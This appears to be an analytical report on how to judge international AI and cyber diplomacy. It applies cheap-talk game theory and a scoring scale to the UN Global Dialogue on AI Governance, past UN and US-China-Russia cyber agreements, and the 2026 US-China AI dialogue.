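A wants B to stay connected in both cases, so it will say "accident" either way. B therefore learns nothing from the call, even when A is telling the truth, and B's expected payoff stays at 1.5. According to lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024), full disclosure is possible when the parties have common interests. At the other extreme, when their interests are directly opposed, talk conveys no information.

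Both tables could describe the same telephone call, and the first depends on the second. If B suspects spying, it will also doubt A's assurance that the agent has stopped. This may be the best theoretical argument for talking regularly. A government that already believes its rival isn't attacking can use the rival's technical warnings instead of having to treat them as a possible trick.

Most real cases lie between the extremes. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can reveal only the range in which the truth lies. In the standard example, the danger of a new AI model is a number between 0 and 1, every value is equally likely, and only A knows it. B chooses how strictly to control such models, also from 0 to 1, and wants strictness to match the danger. A wants B to be stricter than that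 by a fixed amount, *b*, perhaps because B's companies compete with its own. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones. The number of ranges that A can credibly distinguish is the largest whole number *N* for which:

2 × *N* × (*N* − 1) × *b* < 1

If *b* is 0.1, *N* is 2, and A can say only "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". B then picks the middle of the range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is 0.3, A wants a response of 0.4, halfway between B's two responses, so both suit it equally well. Below 0.3 it prefers the lower response and above 0.3 the higher one, so it tells the truth. If *b* falls to 0.05, A can distinguish three ranges. At 0.25 or more, B should ignore A. B can also ignore A at any value of *b*, and then A has no reason to say anything useful, so the formula gives the most that talk can achieve.

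The theory has some laboratory support. In *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, messages became less informative as the players' preferences moved apart. The theory also suggests that a vague warning is sometimes the most precise one a rival will believe, which is one defence of vague wording in diplomacy.

Talk can help governments coordinate as well as inform each other. Two countries might prefer different AI tests but both want to use the same one. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, found that talk produces partial coordination in situations like this, but never complete coordination if the parties' interests conflict even slightly.

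#### Signals that cost something

When talk fails, a government can signal that it is serious by doing something a bluffer would be unwilling to do. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two such signals. A leader can spend resources immediately, for example by moving troops, or make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break.

In the spying example, A could offer B's investigators the agent's complete logs. Suppose this lowers A's payoff by 1 if A is innocent, because the logs reveal some secrets, and by 4 if A is guilty, because they prove the spying. An innocent A ends up with 3 − 1 = 2 if B believes it, which is better than the 1 it gets if B disconnects. A guilty A would end up with 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than 0, so it won't make the offer. B can therefore believe the offer, although it could not believe the call.

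A cost that was the same for both would not have worked, because being believed is worth 2 to an innocent A and 3 to a guilty one, so a guilty A would accept any cost that an innocent A would. Heavy government spending on a summit is therefore weak evidence of sincerity, since an insincere host might gain just as much from the publicity. Talk combined with a cost can still reveal more than talk alone. *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) builds on earlier work showing that more outcomes are possible when a speaker can "burn money".

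Attending a meeting, or inviting another government to one, can show that a leader is serious about talking if it carries political risk at home. Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley over the objections of some members of his own party, including his predecessor, Liz Truss. Beijing could learn more about his intentions from that than from a friendly speech or an invitation that nobody at home opposed.

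### Testing the value of contact

People outside the talks must be able to check the claim "We built a relationship." A judge can record contact separately, without giving it a level on the scale, and look for evidence that it is accumulating.

Attendance lists are the easiest evidence to check. If the same people return, each has a reputation to lose, and a lie at one meeting makes the next less useful. This changes the second payoff table, because A now has to weigh the gain from deceiving B today against B's disbelief next year. The Doty group's ten years are a good sign, as are the seven that Edelman and his colleagues have spent in their dialogue, which they discuss in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). If every delegation is new each time, the series starts again at every session, however long it has run.

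A harder test is whether the talks continue when relations worsen. The unofficial Dartmouth group met in Massachusetts in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Official talks have a worse record. The United States called off the planned start of strategic arms negotiations after Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and the negotiations began only in November 1969. According to Thorbecke, official American-Chinese talks on AI safety stopped for two years before the two sides said in 2026 that they would resume them. Talks that stop when relations are bad may still be useful for negotiation, but they can't be relied on in a crisis.

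A side's later positions can show that it learned something from talks that ended without agreement. Before the talks, an evaluator writes down an idea that only one side holds, then looks for it in the other side's official texts over the following years. The idea should be specific, such as a particular test for whether a model can copy itself, because general concern about safety could come from anywhere. The evaluator should also check whether officials could have learned the idea from published research, as Soviet strategists could have done from *Daedalus*. If an official text includes a detail that only the participants had discussed, the meetings were probably the source.

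#### What studies of expert contacts find

Adler's study is the most encouraging of its kind because it connects expert ideas to a signed treaty. *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a thesis on cooperation between American and Russian nuclear scientists after the Cold War, reports more mixed results. Scientists' networks supported three types of programme in the 1990s that showed promise, but many eventually faltered, and observers have often blamed high-level politics and changing national interests. Experts can apparently prepare an idea and start work on it but can't protect the work when relations between their governments worsen.

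Historical studies like these have no comparison group, and researchers are more likely to write about a dialogue that led somewhere than about the many that led nowhere. An expert who accepts an invitation to Beijing is also probably keener on cooperation than one who declines, so friendly views after the meeting may have been there before it. Organisers could deal with much of this at little expense by asking participants the same questions before and after the meeting, and also asking similar experts who weren't invited. Since changing an expert's mind doesn't necessarily change policy, the study would also have to track whether participants later took government jobs or briefed officials.

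### The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

The UN's Global Dialogue is a good case for these tests because its mandate is almost entirely to talk. The General Assembly told it to share good practice and hold open discussions, to help AI contribute to development and close the digital divide between countries. Safe and trustworthy AI is one of its seven subjects, alongside others such as human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of national rules. The Assembly gave the Dialogue no new money for its secretariat.

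Others expected more from the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of its two co-chairs, described it as aiming for tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. On the opening day, UN secretary-general António Guterres said that governments must "turn global participation into global action", in a statement published by the ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Six months earlier, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had set the more modest test of whether the session would avoid being two days of "scripted national statements".

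#### The first session

The Geneva session of July 2026 met that modest test in part. Delegations brought prepared statements, but participants also responded to each other in thematic sessions. In the United Nations transcript of one of these, a co-chair picked up Guterres's call from the day before for common baselines for the most advanced AI systems and common ways to verify them. The organisers had also consulted widely. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) reports that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. Contact is probably worth most to countries in these regions, since many have no seat in the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes.

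The session also showed how little the delegations agreed on. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compared their statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the largest bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Türkiye and Japan. The only recurring theme was access to AI technology. The delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI development from threatening peace and security.

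According to the UN Innovation Network, the co-chairs' summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", including the need to respect, protect and promote human rights throughout the life of an AI system. The largest bloc's statement didn't mention human rights. That doesn't mean the bloc opposed including them, and every UN member had accepted the resolution that put human rights on the agenda. But because of the omission, anyone judging the talks should treat the summary as the co-chairs' own opinion.

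Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines, among them bans on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. None of the summary's four areas contains a ban. The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

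The Assembly's promise to hold a yearly Dialogue is at level 3 on the scale because the first session took place on time, but this shows only that people met. On the dangers of AI, the session produced nothing above level 0. Aneja and Gupta conclude that the Dialogue "remains exactly that: a dialogue", with no legal authority to turn discussion into commitments. This is accurate, but the General Assembly never gave the Dialogue that authority, so it is fairer to criticize the governments that wrote the mandate and the officials who promised more than the mandate allowed.

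#### Whether contact is accumulating

The Dialogue does poorly at bringing the same people back. The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, and on 16 October 2026 chose ambassadors from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to replace those from El Salvador and Estonia, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The meeting also alternates between Geneva and New York, where many countries have separate missions with different diplomats. Rotation is fair to small states, but it reduces continuity. The scientific panel has more continuity because its members serve for three years.

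The larger gap is the absence of the United States. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States alone pushed back when the UN launched the Dialogue in 2025, and that it stayed away from the launch, while China gave strong support. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta also note that the United States was absent from Geneva. Microsoft and Meta joined the launch, so the UN has some contact with American developers. But the Dialogue can't build a habit of talks between American and Chinese officials if the Americans don't attend.

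The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will allow a direct test of learning, because the statements from Geneva are public and dated. An evaluator could choose two points now, such as whether the Group of 77 and China mentions human rights, and how many delegations support common baselines for the most advanced AI systems. Comparing the Geneva and New York statements on those points would show whether a year of consultations had changed any positions. The General Assembly will review the agreement behind the Dialogue in September 2027 and may then decide whether the meetings should continue. Before then, the UN could publish the number of delegates who attended both sessions.

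## The record of the cyber talks

Governments have discussed hacking and cyber warfare at the UN since 1998, and the United States has made cyber deals with both China and Russia. Enough years have passed to compare states' commitments with what their hackers did next, which is not yet possible for most AI talks. The comparison shows which early signs of success were reliable.

### The UN expert groups

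Russia brought cybersecurity to the UN with a draft resolution in 1998, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to the 2019 fact sheet *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications*. The next year Russia proposed a set of principles on "international information security", but few states supported them, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The Assembly then assigned the subject to a series of Groups of Governmental Experts. Each had 15 to 25 members, met in private over a year or two, and could publish findings only if every member accepted them.

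The first group failed to agree on a report in 2005. The second agreed on one in 2010, but it mostly recommended more talks. In 2013 the third group agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to what states do in cyberspace. This ruled out the argument that hacking falls outside the law altogether, but it didn't settle how existing rules apply. For example, a missile strike on a power station is plainly an attack, but lawyers still disagree about whether using software to switch the station off for an hour is one.

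The fourth group had experts from 20 states, including the United States, Russia and China. In 2015 it agreed on eleven voluntary norms, which the UN's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) sets out in full. In short, states should:

1. Cooperate to make cyberspace more stable and prevent harmful practices.
2. Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker.
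3. Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.
4. Share information and help each other to prosecute criminals and terrorists.
5. Respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression.
6. Not damage critical infrastructure, or impair its services to the public, in breach of international law.
7. Protect their own critical infrastructure.
8. Respond to requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack.
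9. Keep supply chains secure and try to stop the spread of malicious tools.
10. Encourage people to report software flaws responsibly.
11. Not harm other countries' emergency response teams, or use their own teams for attacks.

Most of these norms are about states cooperating or looking after their own systems. The clearest restraints are the promises to leave other countries' critical infrastructure and emergency response teams alone. CFR's *The 2015 GGE Report* (2015) noted that the United States had already been promoting these restraints and that much of the rest came from earlier texts. So the restraints were part of the Americans' starting point, but other governments were accepting them in a UN text for the first time. In December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the report, a level 1 result with unusually wide support.

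#### The failure of 2017

The fifth group broke down in June 2017 over how international law applies. Just Security's *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017) lists three disputed points: the right to take countermeasures (normally unlawful steps that a victim may take to make an offender stop), the right of self-defence, and international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight.

The American expert, Markoff (2017), said in *Explanation of Position* that a report without clear statements on these points would send a destabilising signal. She concluded that those who refused believed their states were "free to act in or through cyberspace to achieve their political ends". *Back to Square One?*, published by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, identifies the opponents as Russia, China and Cuba. Cuba repeated their argument in 2025, saying that applying the laws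 of war to cyberspace meant "tacitly consenting to the possibility of armed conflict" there (UN, *Compendium of statements in explanation of position*, 2025). Both positions probably suited the states that held them, because a recognised right to hit back benefits a country with strong cyber forces but not one that expects accusations.

CFR's *The Year in Review* (2017) gives two accounts of the failure. In one, the experts had agreed on about 95% of the report before Cuba refused at the last minute. In the other, failure was inevitable because the states' positions were irreconcilable. The second account now seems more plausible, because the same disagreement was still unresolved eight years later. The 2015 talks had succeeded partly by leaving the hardest question for later.

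#### Two processes, then one

After the failure, the General Assembly set up two rival processes in 2018. Russia proposed a working group open to all UN members, which was approved by 109 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. The United States sponsored another expert group of 25 members. Both groups reported by consensus in 2021. The expert group's report added guidance on how to carry out the eleven norms, and the working group's report involved every UN member in accepting them. The number of states involved had grown from 20 to more than 190, but the norms were still voluntary and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. The Carnegie Endowment concluded in 2021 that the international system still lacked accountability and adequate safeguards for civilians.

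A second open working group met for eleven week-long sessions and finished in July 2025. Its members agreed by consensus to set up a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, according to the UN's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025). The forum has a yearly plenary, two smaller thematic groups and a review conference every five years. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, welcomed the UN having a standing body after a quarter of a century. He also wanted it to have states review each other's conduct, since he doubted that declarations alone would improve that conduct.

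The UN Global Mechanism held its first plenary in July 2026, and its thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Old disagreements have continued there. At the plenary, Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* notes that any state can block a decision. States also blocked 50 of the 92 companies, researchers and other outsiders who applied to take part, without having to give a reason. The forum may still prove useful, but its permanence is weak evidence of how states will behave.

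### "Cybersecurity" and "information security"

Russia and the West have never agreed on what the talks are about. "Cybersecurity", the usual Western term, means protecting computers, networks and the data on them. "Information security", as Russia and China use it in diplomacy, also covers what people read and watch. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests* gives the Russian definition, which describes a peaceful and stable "global information space", a space that includes newspaper articles as well as computer viruses.

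If a foreign agency plants malware in a power grid, the attack is a matter of both cybersecurity and information security. But if a foreign broadcaster runs a website that criticises the government, a Western diplomat would see free speech, while a Russian one could see a threat to information security. A treaty on information security could therefore help governments justify censorship, which is one reason Western states have resisted it.

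*Information Security Fact Sheet* (2015) records that the first expert group disagreed about whether to discuss the content of information or only the infrastructure that carries it, and about how much to stress the military use of cyber tools. According to ORF, an Indian think tank, the West mainly wanted to contain economic espionage and crime, while Russia and China wanted a treaty and a role for governments in controlling the flow of information.

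UN diplomats avoided the problem by using a phrase that belongs to neither side, "security of and in the use of information and communications technologies". The phrase is clumsy, but it kept the talks going for years, though it did not bring the two sides' aims closer together. The issue of content has since entered the talks anyway, because Western governments also object to foreign propaganda operations. The 2025 report expresses concern about states' "covert information campaigns". Even so, Russia responded to that report by calling again for a convention on "international information security" and rejecting the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law.

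### The infrastructure norm and later intrusions

The norm against damaging critical infrastructure, written by a group that included a Russian expert, had a bad start. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the expert report containing it, hackers cut electricity to more than 200,000 people in western Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged officers of Russian military intelligence with the attack.

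Volt Typhoon is a less clear case. Microsoft gave this name in 2023 to a Chinese state hacking group that had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water operators. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five years, so it was inside them within four years of the 2015 report. The networks held little worth spying on, and the agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt services in a future crisis, such as a war over Taiwan. China publicly denied responsibility, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting with Americans in Geneva.

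Volt Typhoon may not have broken the norm as the experts wrote it. The norm forbids activity that damages infrastructure or impairs its services, and the group is not known to have switched anything off. A government could place malware in a rival's power stations and still claim to respect the norm until it used the malware. The norm also covers a state's acts only when they are "contrary to its obligations under international law", and the experts could not agree in 2017 on what some of those obligations were.

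Other countries besides China do this too. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American military hackers had placed code inside Russia's power grid. Meyer says that planting malware in rivals' civilian infrastructure is evidently widespread and that states have often broken the norms. No government seems to have given up a capability because of the 2015 text.

A government that accuses another of attacking a hospital or a power grid can cite the norm, which the accused state accepted. The 2025 report expresses "serious concern" about attacks on critical infrastructure but does not name any state responsible for one. Because the report required consensus, any state it accused would have had to agree to being named.

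### The 2015 agreement on commercial espionage

American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans. By September 2015 the Obama administration was threatening sanctions, and Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. Xi Jinping came to Washington the following week.

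#### What the presidents promised

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, with the aim of giving companies a competitive advantage. China had not previously accepted the American distinction between spying for national security and stealing for business, so its position had changed, at least on paper. China repeated the promise to Britain a month later, and G20 leaders adopted a similar text that November.

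The promise had three large gaps. It did not cover spying on governments, so it would have allowed the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the American government's personnel agency, which came to light that summer. A government could deny that it had "knowingly" supported a contractor. Outsiders can rarely prove why a hacker wanted a file. In The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors*, an analyst pointed out that big South Korean and Japanese companies also make military products, so a theft from one of them can serve either a commercial or a military purpose.

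The agreement had better supporting arrangements than most summit texts. Named ministers on both sides would meet twice a year, starting by the end of 2015, to review how quickly and how well each country answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime. Officials could raise disputes through a hotline. The agreement reached level 2 because it had an owner, a procedure and a date. It reached level 3 when the ministers met on time in December 2015 and twice more in 2016.

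#### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on the promise itself comes from FireEye, an American network security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) covers 72 groups that its analysts believed worked from China or for Chinese interests. The analysts found 262 cases in which one of these groups had broken into a victim's network, 182 of them in the United States. They counted the active intrusions in each month from February 2013 to May 2016, and the number had fallen steeply by the end of that period.

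Journalists gave the fall in Chinese cyberattacks different starting dates, and each date favours a different cause. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* described a decrease since early 2013, when its chart begins. The security firm Mandiant exposed a hacking unit of the Chinese army that February, so this date suggests that embarrassment was the cause. China Digital Times (2016) dated the fall from 2014, the year of the first American criminal charges against Chinese officers. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) credited the agreement and reported that attacks dropped to ten per month after it.

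FireEye dated the start of the decline in activity to mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. SecurityWeek noted that activity fell further just before Xi's visit and stayed low afterwards. FireEye thought China might have arranged the drop before the visit to avoid bad publicity.

The chart has three weaknesses. FireEye sees mainly its own customers, so a change in who buys its services can change the count. The chart shows active intrusions, so one that lasts a year presumably appears in twelve monthly totals, and the line can fall because victims remove hackers sooner. Intrusions also take time to discover. The typical one that Mandiant investigated in 2015 had gone unnoticed for 146 days, so the chart probably undercounts intrusions in its last few months. This delay can't explain a decline that began in 2014, but it makes the low numbers after the agreement weaker evidence that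 it worked.

#### Four rival explanations

The American charges fit the timing of the decline well but explain its geographic spread less well. On 19 May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, the first time it had charged a foreign government's staff with commercial cyber espionage. The decline covered victims in the United States and 25 other countries, and an American indictment gave Chinese officers less reason to leave Italian or Japanese companies alone than American ones.

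China's own reforms could explain a wider fall in intrusions. In February 2014 Xi took charge of a new body for internet security, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for officers to use state equipment for private jobs. At the end of 2015 he moved the military's cyber units into a new force. Fewer freelancers and tighter control would have reduced intrusions even if Xi had never met Obama.

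The threat of sanctions is the hardest cause to separate from the talks, because it helped persuade China to negotiate. Obama had signed an order in April 2015 allowing sanctions against hackers, and newspapers reported before Xi's visit that American officials were preparing to use it. The Washington Post also reported that Chinese police had arrested several hackers at American request shortly before Xi arrived. If the threat was the main reason China gave way, the agreement was how it did so, and sanctions without talks might have had a similar effect or led to retaliation.

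Of the possible explanations for the decline, better concealment would leave the smallest real drop in intrusions. In 2016 FireEye described the threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated, and still successful". After a report exposed its tools in late 2014, one group replaced them and added ways to avoid detection. If concealment accounted for most of the decline, investigators should later have found intrusions from the quiet years, and they did find some.

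FireEye rejected the idea that the agreement was a turning point and credited a mixture of reform, exposure and American pressure. But its own cases offer a little evidence that the agreement mattered in a more specific way. FireEye listed ten cases of hacking against companies between September 2015 and May 2016. In several of them the hackers collected passwords or packed up files, but in none did FireEye describe business secrets leaving the network. Its analysts may have missed any theft, but a government that wanted to keep its access without openly breaking the promise might have behaved similarly.

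#### The no-talks comparison

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the trend. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, reported a 90% fall in intrusions over two years. If the level was 100 in mid-2014, it was 10 in mid-2016. If it fell by the same percentage every month, it would already have been about 24 when the presidents met. The table applies the Helm-Sprinz score, taking zero intrusions as the best achievable result.

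| What would have happened without the talks | Level in mid-2016 without them | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier decline continues | 10 | 0 |
| Intrusions stay at their September 2015 level | 24 | 0.58 |
| Intrusions climb back to half their mid-2014 level | 50 | 0.80 |

The first line is probably too harsh, because China may have cut its hacking before the summit to help it succeed. Counting only from the signing date would miss any such effect. The third line assumes that the indictments and the reforms had little lasting effect, which also seems unlikely. The agreement probably helped, but nobody can show it from these numbers. The count also includes spying that the agreement allowed, so it only roughly measures the thefts the agreement banned.

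The pledge deserves level 3 after one year because the American security executives and government advisers whom Reuters interviewed thought China was keeping it. Level 4 would require better evidence that the talks caused the change.

#### The return

The encouraging reports continued for about two years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a hacking campaign that it said they had carried out with China's Ministry of State Security. The alleged victims included more than 45 American technology companies and government agencies. Britain and other allies joined the accusation, and China denied it.

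The details of the 2018 case support two of the rival explanations. The hackers worked with a civilian ministry, while the officers charged in 2014 belonged to the army, which suggests that some commercial hacking had moved from one part of the state to another. The hackers also broke into companies that manage other companies' computer systems, and from there could reach many clients. One such intrusion can replace dozens of separate ones, so the number of break-ins can fall while the amount of stolen material does not. The campaign had begun around 2014, so some of the hacking described as a "return" had never stopped.

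By then the talks that supported the agreement had also ended. The Trump administration replaced the ministers' dialogue with a new one, which met in October 2017 and then stopped as relations worsened and a trade war began. The United States no longer had a meeting where it could raise violations, and it had already imposed tariffs, so China had less to lose by breaking its promise.

### The 2021 ransomware talks

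Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In May 2021 a gang that American officials believed was working from Russia used it to attack Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. The company shut the pipeline for several days, and drivers emptied filling stations across the south-east.

Joe Biden raised the attacks with Vladimir Putin when they met in Geneva on 16 June. He gave Putin a list of 16 sectors that he said should be off limits, including energy and water, and they agreed that experts from both governments would discuss the subject. The United States was mostly asking Russia to follow a norm it had endorsed in 2015, against letting its territory be used for unlawful cyber operations.

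Less than three weeks later REvil, another Russian-speaking gang, attacked the software company Kaseya and through it up to 1,500 businesses. Biden called Putin on 9 July and said the United States would take any necessary action to defend itself. On 13 July REvil's websites disappeared, and neither government explained why. The gang came back in September, and in October a group of governments broke into its servers and forced it offline.

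The talks produced a visible result on 14 January 2022. Russia's security service, the FSB, announced that it had searched 25 addresses linked to 14 alleged members of REvil and seized cash, cryptocurrency and 20 expensive cars. It said it had acted at the request of the United States. An American official said one of the men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

The effect of the talks is easier to establish here than in 2015. The FSB attributed the raids to the American request, and Russia had rarely arrested hackers who attacked only foreigners, so the raids would probably not have happened without the talks. But Russia gave up very little by carrying them out, because other governments had already broken up the gang. The raids also came while Russian troops were massing around Ukraine, and hackers had defaced Ukrainian government websites the night before. Many observers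 suspected that Russia was showing Washington what cooperation it could offer, or withdraw, in the larger dispute.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. In April a senior Russian security official said the United States had closed the channel for cyber talks. A Russian court later sentenced eight of the men, mainly for offences involving stolen payment cards, and in 2025 released four of them because they had already served their time. Ransom payments fell in 2022 but passed $1 billion in 2023, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency.

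In late January 2022, an observer could reasonably have rated the talks a success. The request was narrow, the experts were named, and arrests had followed within seven months. By late April the talks had ended. The request had never covered the gangs' safe haven as a whole, and Russia had made no promise that would outlast its interest in better relations with Washington.

### Which results lasted

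The table includes the 2013 hotline between Washington and Moscow and the UN contact directory for comparison. A rating can fall when an arrangement lapses or a state breaks its promise.

| Result | Level after one year | Level after five years or more |
|---|---|---|
| UN agreement that international law applies in cyberspace, 2013 | 1 | 1, now with all UN members |
| US-Russian cyber line, 2013 | 2 | 3, after its use in 2016 |
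| Eleven UN norms, 2015 | 1 | 1, despite repeated breaches |
| Obama-Xi promise on commercial theft, 2015 | 3, cause uncertain | 1 |
| US-Chinese ministers' dialogue and hotline, 2015 | 3 | 0 |
| Fifth UN expert group, 2017 | 0 | 0 |
| Two UN reports, 2021 | 1 | 1 |
| US-Russian ransomware talks, 2021 | 3, before they ended | 0 |
| UN contact directory, 2024 | 2 | Too early |
| UN permanent forum, agreed 2025 | 3, but only for meeting on time | Too early |

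The UN texts outlasted the two bilateral deals, but the deals came closer to changing what hackers did. The texts survived largely because they required little of states. No state had to dismantle anything, and a state that broke a norm could go on endorsing it. The UN also has staff and a calendar that do not depend on good relations between two presidents. This pattern fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument about shallow promises.

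Both bilateral deals followed an American threat, and both concerned something the other government could largely control. Neither outlasted the conditions that produced it. The American pressure on China had become a general trade dispute by 2018, and Russia gave up any hope of better relations when it invaded Ukraine. The Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963 lasted far longer and was useful in two wars, because both governments wanted it to work whether or not they were on good terms.

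Some early signs were poor predictors. Unanimous support for the norms was almost no guide to conduct, since Russia's hackers attacked Ukraine's grid on the day the norms received that support. First-year press verdicts and counts of intrusions that began before the talks made the 2015 agreement look more successful than it was. Scheduled ministerial meetings showed that both sides were serious for a while, but a new administration could drop them.

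A better early sign was whether a government had something to lose by breaking its word, and whether it would still have it three years later. Wording that ruled out easy excuses would also have helped. The norm on infrastructure allowed states to plant malware as long as they did not use it, and the promise on commercial theft allowed them to blame contractors. Both gaps were visible when the texts appeared. These are only rules of thumb because they rest on a handful of cases, but they suggest checking after a year, after the first change of leader on either side, and after the first serious quarrel.

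## The United States-China AI talks, assessed in full

The main AI agreements between the United States and China date from September 2026, so they are too new for most of the later checks that the cyber record suggests. The rest of the procedure already works on them, and this section assesses them as of 6 December 2026.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

For the first official dialogue, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. MacCarthy and Schonander call this a mismatch. The meeting produced no agreed text, and the two governments held no further official AI dialogue for 28 months. The presidents agreed the Lima sentence on nuclear weapons during that gap, but at a summit rather than through the dialogue.

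AI returned to the agenda when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Bessent promised a "protocol" of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to Lawder's Reuters report, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed only that the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

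Two months later, officials were still arranging the talks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side but that the dates, participants and agenda had not been settled. The talks would be the first on AI between the two governments under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

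The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade talks. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the two sides, and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), discusses AI only in its last sentence, despite its title.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last day, Kelly and colleagues wrote that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. Late that night the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and a channel, and China published its own list of results the next day. Kelly and colleagues were still right in one sense that there was no formal agreement, because each government issued its own text.

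The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and unresolved disputes over AI chips. Their fourth meeting of the year is due in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami and will probably focus on tariff cuts and a trade truce, according to AsiaOne.

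### Purpose and starting point

Both September texts give the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views, which any meeting would achieve. Bessent was more specific in a speech in New York on 10 November, when he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents.

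The aim that American officials stress has changed from one meeting to the next. The May protocol against non-state actors is missing from the AI passages of both September texts, and by 20 November Bessent was presenting human involvement in military decisions as a major achievement of the trip. These changes let anyone defending the talks later pick whichever aim was best met. It is fairer to judge the talks by the aims in the September texts and the 10 November speech. Restated as actions, those aims are that each government promptly warns the other of serious AI incidents and that the two share methods for testing models before release.

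The governments started with military lines and embassies but no line for AI incidents, so a single useful warning would be a real change. They had already written a lot about human control, including the Lima sentence and years of Chinese statements about AI in general, so another statement of the principle would add little.

### The readouts line by line

The table shows the two governments' accounts of the 2026 meetings side by side. The American wording for September comes from the fact sheet, as quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

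| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the May summit | A "protocol" to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the two governments |
| Name of the dialogue, September | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
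| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shared term | Both presidents agreed to say "super intelligence" | Nothing |
| Military AI, November | Humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Nothing specific; Xi wants AI to remain under human control |

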